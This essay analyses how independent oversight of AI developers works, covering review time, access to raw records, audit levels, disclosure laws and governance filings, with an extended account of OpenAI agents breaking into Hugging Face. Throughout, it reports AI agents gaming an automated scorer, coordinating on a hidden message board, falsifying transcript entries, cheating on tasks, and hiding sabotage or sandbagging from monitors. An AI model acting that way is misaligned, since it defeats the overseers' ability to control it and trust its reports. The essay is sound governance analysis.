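Most of these are strong repairs because they don't depend on anyone remembering a rule. They also required substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The monitoring still relies on people at the last stage, when staff have 30 minutes to establish that a most serious alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

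The blocking check is the closest to a formal veto, but its strength depends on the passing score and on who can grant an exception, and OpenAI's safety overview gives neither. Evidence that the check had stopped a model would make it more convincing.

Outsiders could confirm little of this. They could see that OpenAI released Astra later than it might have, and they can test the released model. Users can also notice when the monitoring in its products interrupts a task. Only people with access can see the isolation of research systems, the coverage of internal monitoring and the results of the blocking check. Under the scoring rule above, the isolation would get full marks for the kind of change but only half for verification until someone independent had tested it.

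OpenAI did test for the original fault, and it used the right sort of test. It gave its models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

The test is still OpenAI's own, run in a simulation, and its value depends on how many times OpenAI ran it. A 3 percent attack rate would be alarming in a company that runs thousands of agents, yet a model with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 tests without an attack.

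OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found this mainly when it had instructed the model to hide, and Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor overall. But both the monitoring and the alignment check become less reliable if a model can conceal what it is doing.

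Cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute suggest that fixing OpenAI's own systems would not be enough. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models, Axios reported in August. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Better barriers at OpenAI don't protect other organisations that run its models, so the change in the models' behaviour matters more to them. That change may not last from one version to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September, was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI did catch the problem before release, which is some evidence that its testing works.

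These repairs are better evidence of OpenAI's response to a public disaster than of any overseer's authority. Experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) thought OpenAI's policies might already have required a pause in developing the models involved. It would help to know whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee had pointed out the gap in monitoring before July. If someone had and managers did not fix it, that body lacked influence over a critical finding. If nobody had, the members of both bodies may not have known which training runs the company was monitoring.

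## Review time compared with the complexity of the system

Members of OpenAI's safety bodies may have missed the gap in monitoring because they never had time to look for it. A common claim is that a reviewer who lacks the time to understand a proposal will approve it, whatever her formal powers. Research on patents strongly supports this claim, though the effect is only partial, and research on drug approvals supports it less strongly.

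### Patent examiners after a promotion

Examiners at the US patent office can and often do refuse applications. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on each application. In that time she reads it, searches for earlier inventions that resemble it, writes her decision and answers the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that the applicant deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant one.

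The office also cuts examiners' hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at the top grade. For compound tools, one of the simplest, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, used these cuts in review time to measure the effects of time pressure. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's work with their own work at earlier grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners were not simply getting better applications.

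Examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion and were 18.6 percentage points higher at the top grade than they had been at the junior grade. The difference was 10.3 points when Frakes and Wasserman accounted separately for years of experience.

An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell if she stayed at the same grade. After nine years at the top grade, it was more than five percentage points lower than when she reached that grade. This pattern does not fit the alternative explanation that examiners become more lenient with age or better at recognising good inventions. The rate rose even at the earlier promotions, after which a colleague still checked examiners' decisions, so the removal of that check at the last two promotions cannot explain all of the increases.

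At least some of the extra patents were probably mistakes. Examiners with less time did less searching of their own and were less likely to object that an invention was obvious, an objection that takes especially long to prepare. The inventions they approved were also less likely to be patented in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar rules and spend more on each application.

The estimates for the lower grades rely on examiners who waited unusually long for promotion, so they may not apply to people who rose quickly. Still, the study is good evidence that time matters separately from formal authority. Examiners who received the top promotions had more power to decide alone but less time to do it, and they refused applications less often. Halving the time changed the outcome for only 10 to 19 of every 100 applications.

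### Drug approvals before a deadline

A company cannot sell a new drug in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so a reviewer who runs out of time could in principle keep the drug off the market. Since 1992, however, drug companies have paid fees that fund extra staff, and the FDA has been expected to meet deadlines. It is supposed to decide within six months for the most important drugs and, since 1997, within ten months for most others. If it misses too many deadlines, it risks losing resources. An unsafe approval can also damage the agency, but less predictably and often years later.

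Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

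FDA officials disputed the study. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) then looked at a longer period and again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Based on evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, the paper suggests that staff were cutting short the last stage of the review, when the agency settles a drug's label and decides how to manage its risks.

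Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also criticized the 2008 study. One possible alternative explanation is that a drug with puzzling trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be unfinished when the deadline approaches, and it may also be more dangerous however long the review lasts.

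Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this difficulty by studying approval dates that have little to do with any particular drug. Regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, approvals surge before Thanksgiving and the Lunar New Year only in places that celebrate them. Drugs approved in these periods had more serious side effects, and they estimated that the haste causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

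That range is wide, and companies may also hurry to finish their own part of the work before a holiday, so the drug evidence is weaker than the patent evidence. It still suggests that reviewers can approve in haste, even when they could safely do nothing, if being late has worse consequences for them than being wrong. It therefore helps to know what happens to the proposal and the reviewer when a deadline passes.

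### What to compare the time with

Calendar days are the easiest measure of a review but often the least informative. A US patent application can take several years, but the examiner spends only about 19 hours on it. Reviewer hours are a better measure, but 19 hours might be plenty for a hand tool and far too few for a new kind of computer chip.

The patent office adjusts for complexity by giving examiners 2.3 times as long for artificial intelligence applications as for compound tools. But it has hardly changed its allowances since 1976, except to add two hours to every application in 2010. An allowance that was once reasonable can become too short as the technology gets more complicated.

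Review hours can also be divided by the amount of material. Pages are easy to count, but the company under review decides how many there are, and a long document can still leave out the important part. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Anthropic still chooses what goes into them. Hours per new capability better reflects how much a reviewer has to understand, although people can disagree about what counts as one capability.

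Suppose a committee of four has ten working days to review an AI model, and each member can spend three hours a day on it. The company sends 300 pages describing four new capabilities. For a later model, it allows the same ten days but sends 3,000 pages describing eight new capabilities.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Review window | 10 working days | 10 working days |
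| Total reviewer hours | 120 | 120 |
| Hours per new capability | 30 | 15 |
| Time per page, if the members divide the pages | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Time per page, if every member reads everything | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |

At two minutes a page, each member had time to read the earlier file three times but has time to read less than a third of the new one. The first two rows alone would make the review look as thorough as before. The four members could still cover all 3,000 pages by dividing them up. But if they divide the pages at random, and a danger can be noticed only by someone who has read two particular pages, there is about a 75 percent chance that nobody reads both.

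Adding reviewers would not solve this, because each person would still need as long to read the whole file. The review window would have to grow to 100 working days to give every member six minutes a page again.

It is more useful to compare the time allowed with the time a competent review would need. Reviewers could estimate this before they learn the deadline, then list the tests they had to skip. If they estimated 400 hours and got 120, they had 30 percent of the time they thought they needed. Reviewers might exaggerate out of caution or because they are paid by the hour, but an outsider could check whether the skipped tests mattered.

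### How long outsiders have had to test AI models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 they sometimes had less than a week. One tester called the change reckless.

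*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists testing periods that developers and outside evaluators had stated publicly up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The table shows some of these periods and the number of weekdays in each.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Stated period | Weekdays |
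|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week | 5 |
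| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days | 6 |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers the minimum for most evaluations of serious risks. The UK institute had three days for Claude Opus 4.6. It had tested earlier Claude models and could presumably reuse some of its work, so three days may have been enough to run a narrow set of tests, but surely not to design new ones.

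Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, had this problem with the same model. It received a first version on 24 January and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Unlike a patent examiner in that position, it did not have to approve anything, but Anthropic released the model without its assessment, so the practical result was the same as if Apollo had approved it.

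The published review periods did not decline steadily after the reports of April 2025, and METR's became longer that summer. The periods are hard to compare because evaluators run different tests and some count the time differently. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that METR's work took 15 days, while METR reports three weeks. The two figures would agree if OpenAI counted only working days. Many evaluations have no published review period. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR (2026) lists the kinds of access OpenAI provided but not how long METR had them.

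Meanwhile, models have become much more capable. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents at the leading companies complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least when the results are easy to check. Three working days would not give an evaluator enough time to have an expert complete even one of the longer projects by hand for comparison. A week of testing in 2026 therefore covers a smaller part of what a model can do than a week did in 2023.

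### The US government's review of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials were concerned about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

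Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that about 20 partners had access to GPT-5.6 during the review. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request came out. Officials had previewed the model's abilities before that news, so the full review took longer than two weeks.

The government had influence, since OpenAI restricted a finished product that the company wanted to sell. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The government's request was not an order, but refusing it would have been risky. Earlier that month, a government directive had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

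It is less clear how thorough the review was. At the start, Altman hoped to release the model widely a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI did so. Perhaps the officials found nothing that required more time, or perhaps they were working to OpenAI's schedule. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many people tested the model, for how many hours, and what they had planned to do but didn't. Accounts even differ on whether the Commerce Department or the White House gave the final clearance.

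GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, later misbehaved often when OpenAI recreated the Hugging Face evaluation. The government's testers may have been looking only at what criminals or foreign spies could do with the model, so this does not prove that they had too little time. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set up a voluntary process for developers to share a model with the government 30 days before release. That would give officials about 20 working days, roughly the European minimum, if they can start testing on the first day.

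### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A developer can also give itself more time by slowing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

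As an experiment, Anthropic said it would not use a new frontier model for research on improving future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this far too short. He compared it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He also imagined that six more generations of Claude models might follow once AI begins to improve itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

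Häggström judged the wait by how much it would slow AI down. It might be more useful as time for review, because testers could look for problems before the model starts to influence its successors. Fourteen days include ten working days, more than most of the outside evaluators in the table had. But the commitment does not require anyone to finish a review, so the wait could end with the tests incomplete. A stronger rule would end the wait only when a named reviewer had completed the tests and accepted the results.

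The number of reviewers also matters. Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work when it delayed pretraining its next model, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If some of them review models, the company could fit many more hours of review into the same 14 days.

### What automated review changes

Software can examine far more of a model's behaviour than people can. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Automated checks flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a person needed 20 minutes to check each task, the whole set would take about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. For routine checks like these, an evaluator with good software might do more in three days than a team of people could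 in three months.

People still have to find out what the software missed. Suppose the reviewers choose 100 unflagged tasks at random, check them by hand and find nothing wrong. The true rate of missed problems could still be as high as 3 percent, or about 1,600 tasks. To be confident that the rate was below 0.1 percent, they would have to check about 3,000 tasks, which would take 1,000 hours. This assumes the reviewers can recognise a problem when they see one, but Astra could sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

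Software also cannot determine what a result means. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

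## Access to raw information

Extra review time is of little use if reviewers spend it reading what the party under review has prepared for them. The other indicators depend on access to raw information, because reviewers cannot refuse a proposal, record a dissent or demand a repair over a problem they don't know about.

The people who build a system are usually the first to learn of its problems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes this point about dangerous AI capabilities and recommends formal channels for technical staff to report them to an oversight board.

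The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in illustrate the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an AI agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI found and fixed a related breach in early July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

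A safety committee briefed by those leaders could not have objected to the message board, however much power the committee had. Someone who could read the original alerts might have objected, but only if they recognised which alert mattered. NASA's safety representatives attended the meetings about Columbia's wing and still accepted the analysis, so access alone is not enough.

### A nuclear safety board loses access

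Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The board can make formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot order the department to act. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 33* reported that the board had a staff of about 100, including eight resident inspectors at five sites.

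In May 2018 the department replaced its 2001 manual on dealing with the board with a new directive, Order 140.1. DNFSB's *Board Concerns with Order 140.1* and DNFSB's *Public Hearing on the Department of Energy's Order 140.1* list the main changes:

- The order defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people beyond the site boundary, which left out the workers.
- It allowed the department to refuse access to lower-hazard nuclear facilities and any others that it thought could not harm people off site.
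- It allowed the department to withhold drafts and keep the board out of meetings where officials were still making up their minds.
- Contractors, who run most of the sites, had to pass every request to a department liaison and answer only when the liaison told them to.

The department said it was updating an old manual, clarifying responsibilities and making its statements consistent, which are ordinary aims for a large organisation. Engineers may also write less frankly if outsiders read their drafts, and a contractor who answers on the spot may get something wrong. Dan Brouillette, the deputy secretary, thought the order would do much less harm than the board feared.

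None of the DNFSB's members agreed with him. They expected to lose access to facilities, documents and staff, and with it the ability to make well-founded recommendations. The board also argued that the Atomic Energy Act lets the board, not the department, decide what falls within the board's oversight. Under the order, the department could reduce the board's reach by giving a facility a lower hazard rating. The board could ask for the information behind a rating, which was a partial safeguard.

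The restriction on drafts may have been the most damaging. The US surveillance court has most of its influence before an application is final. A safety board that sees only finished documents misses that stage and has to persuade officials to reopen a decision.

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order contained restrictions that were not in the law at the time and broke with long-standing practice. Congress had already responded in December 2019 by amending the law to require "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary, whatever a facility's hazard rating. The amendment also barred the board from publishing the department's protected internal deliberations. This was a sensible answer to the worry about frankness, because it restricts publication without limiting what the board can read.

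The department replaced the order in June 2020, according to HSToday. DOE's *Desk Reference* for the new version accepts that the board may have the information it considers necessary, although the board can request only existing documents. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reported that concerns about access continued after the revision. GAO recommended a written agreement between the two agencies, and they signed one in 2022.

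The dispute has since returned. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board's chair wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026 about new refusals. The department had denied the board unredacted reports from top officials, operational databases, and schedules of highly hazardous activities, without which inspectors can hardly observe that work.

*DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), on the campaign site nuclear-news, says that administrations of both parties left seats on the board empty until only one of its five members remained. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations, so the energy secretary would not have to respond publicly even if an inspector found a serious hazard. Those public responses are the board's main source of influence. The board appears to have less real authority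 than it had in 2018, even though its legal right to information is stronger.

### Inspectors general and "all records"

Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who investigates waste and misconduct. A 1978 law gives inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other laws protected grand jury testimony, wiretap recordings and credit reports. FBI lawyers reviewed files before handing them over.

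The secrecy laws had good reasons, such as protecting witnesses, and the inspector general eventually got the records because the attorney general or the deputy approved his requests when asked. But the approvals took time, and he had to depend on the permission of the people he was investigating. A count of final refusals would have missed both the delay and the dependence.

Other agencies made similar arguments. In 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress about restricted access to records at the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board. In 2015, the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that inspectors general's right to "all records" did not always override the secrecy laws. Congress reversed this conclusion in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. Inspectors general now have access unless a law specifically mentions them and limits their access,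 with separate rules for some grand jury material.

### Signs of real access

Both disputes were about the terms of access, which outsiders can often learn without seeing any secret records. Four questions are especially useful.

| Question | Sign of real access | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the documents? | The reviewer searches the files or draws a random sample. | The organisation selects them. |
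| What happens to requests? | A log gives the date of each request, the date of the answer and the reason for any refusal. | Officials refuse informally or keep postponing an answer. |
| Can the reviewer interview staff alone? | She picks the people and meets them without their managers. | Staff need permission to talk, or a manager attends. |
| Who controls publication? | The reviewer decides, after the organisation has had a chance to correct errors and identify secrets. | The organisation can delete findings or delay the report. |

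Who chooses the documents can matter more than how many the reviewer gets. Suppose a company has 1,000 test records, ten of which reveal a serious fault. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and one who reads 300 at random has a 97 percent chance. If the company chooses the records and wants to hide the fault, it can give her 990 without including any of the ten.

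A request log without refusals may mean that the organisation is open, or that reviewers have stopped asking for things they expect it to refuse. An answer that arrives after the decision it was meant to inform is in effect a refusal, so the log should also include the date of that decision.

### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. The levels depend largely on how much the auditor has to trust the company.

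| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited access and much reliance on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is accurate | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some trust still required | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
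| 3 | Few untested assumptions, and all relevant systems and processes | The same, with much greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough access and checking to expose deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At level 1, an auditor might report that a model refused dangerous requests in her tests, but she could not say whether the company runs a less restricted version internally or whether managers ignored a warning about it. So that auditors can answer such questions, Brundage and colleagues want them to have access to governance records and staff interviews as well as to models, training processes and the allocation of computing power.

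The scale makes it harder for a company to present a narrow test as a full audit. But it is a proposal, and several of its many contributors have an interest in more auditing because they work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research. They may still be right that companies should not assess themselves.

### What OpenAI let METR see

The Decoder reported that in late July 2026 METR called on AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour and open the worst ones to independent investigators. On 29 July METR agreed terms with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

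OpenAI set the period METR investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. The two agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free model use.

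The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices. They could request data but not search the company's systems themselves, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not question the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

METR's visit was supposed to last two days. It started with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and had about 285 by the end. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this search had missed, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but METR found only three of the agents that wrote them in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts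 covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

METR had asked for broader data and offered to go ahead without it if the report could state what was missing. OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without the data because collecting it would take time. After the check, OpenAI invited METR back for a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact actions that produced them and concluded that it had just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

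OpenAI deserves credit for providing more information, since nothing obliged it to. METR's freedom to describe the gaps may have helped, because publishing that investigators had seen only 30 percent of the activity would have made OpenAI look bad. Other reviewers can also copy the random check when an organisation chooses which documents they see.

### What METR added to OpenAI's account

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR found that their main motive was instead to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The models could already produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

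OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day as METR's, 26 August, still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Better protection for the answers would address that motive, but agents with the motive METR found would still have had a reason to attack.

METR also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though three to six had briefly considered it.

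The two reports also differ on the agents' records. METR found small falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently from agents testing ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had altered a stored log afterwards, since METR found no successful case of that either. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably not have suspected that any transcripts contained false entries.

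Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR described the instructions in general terms and reported that OpenAI clearly told agents to solve each task only in the intended way.

### Who read the transcripts and who edited the report

METR had the raw records but could not read most of them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what it could. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the attacking agents. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled its investigators.

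In practice, the investigators were relying on summaries again, although they had commissioned these themselves and could consult the originals. A model from another company might have been less sympathetic to the agents, but OpenAI would have had good reason not to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could avoid that problem if it were capable enough.

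OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used, and commented on emphasis and tone. METR made changes in response to those comments.

In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it wrote that OpenAI had not, except where noted in the text. This safeguard is useful because a reviewer can warn readers that a finding is missing without revealing it. Its value depends on METR's willingness to give such a warning, and METR needs companies to keep inviting it. METR admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.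 It stood by its conclusions, and the report contains enough unflattering material to make heavy censorship unlikely.

### Security and confidentiality

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors, and a description of an unfixed security flaw can help attackers. Each additional person with access to a powerful model also increases the risk that it leaks. Brundage and colleagues agree that many safety details should stay confidential. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

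They also suggest that AI could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. METR's experience is a reason for caution, particularly if the company supplies the model and the auditor cannot check the originals.

Most of these reasons justify limits on who sees the records and what those people publish, but they are weaker reasons for letting the company decide which records an approved reviewer may see or which questions she may ask. OpenAI trusted METR with more than a thousand transcripts of its models' private reasoning, so secrecy alone hardly explains why the investigation did not cover decisions by OpenAI's staff.

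Records of those decisions would reveal more about OpenAI's oversight than the transcripts do. They would show who heard about the 27 June alert, whether anyone wanted to stop the test, and what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the break-in. In its July statement, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on the new security controls, but it did not say whether members could also see the original alerts or question the people who had handled them.

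## What outside observers can learn about AI oversight bodies

No law requires OpenAI to publish what its Safety and Security Committee sees, asks for or decides, or requires Anthropic to do so for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders depend on what employees are willing to tell them and on documents that companies write for other reasons, such as complying with AI laws, selling shares or defending a lawsuit.

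### Disclosures under AI laws

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply to the largest developers, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the detail in Europe comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
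| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework, important changes to it with reasons, and a report on each new model | A similar framework and similar reports | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports, reports of serious incidents, and documents the European Commission requests |
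| Who enforces the rules | The attorney general | The attorney general | The Commission, since August 2026 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Outside observers can learn something about formal authority from these rules, which require a developer to describe how it governs its safety decisions. None of the rules requires a developer to publish how often an overseer refused something, how often members dissented or how many repairs are overdue. The rules are slightly more useful on access to information, since California requires the report on a new model to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it.

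Officials learn more than the public does. Incident reports in California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A developer may also redact trade secrets and security details, but it must say what kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about whether a developer is following its own framework. If OpenAI's framework promised that the committee would review every major release, OpenAI could be fined for falsely claiming to have kept that promise. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with Californian and European law, contains no such promise. It mentions the committee once, as a body to which OpenAI will present important changes to the framework "for oversight". OpenAI promises to publish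 those changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, but not the committee's opinion of them. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, rather than the committee, oversees the risks.

According to OpenAI, the *Preparedness Framework* gives the committee a larger role, in which it oversees managers' decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. "Oversees" could mean anything from reading a yearly summary to overruling the managers.

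Federal testing adds little to the public record. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to release it.

### Promises to the attorneys general

OpenAI made further commitments in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. Only the attorneys general can enforce these commitments, but outsiders can check some of them.

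The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company one year later, covers two points that concern the committee. The OpenAI Foundation had a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano with less than seven weeks left. Anyone can verify the appointment from a list of directors. Christiano and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, are now the only members of the foundation's 11-person board who are not also directors of the company.

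The foundation also has to give the committee enough staff and resources. That commitment matters more to the committee's real authority, but outsiders cannot check it because the foundation does not have to publish how many staff there are or what they do.

The Californian agreement lets Kolter attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information the board receives, according to the Associated Press interview that Fortune published in 2025. This is a real right of access, but it covers information that managers have already prepared for directors.

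### Stock market filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the US must first file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so it is usually more reliable than a company's blog.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) shows how control of the company is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will choose a majority of the directors, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. He described the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

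Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of those founders, so he could help overrule the trustees who choose the directors, even though the directors check his decisions. Overruling the trustees also requires employees' votes, which is some protection, especially if many employees care about safety.

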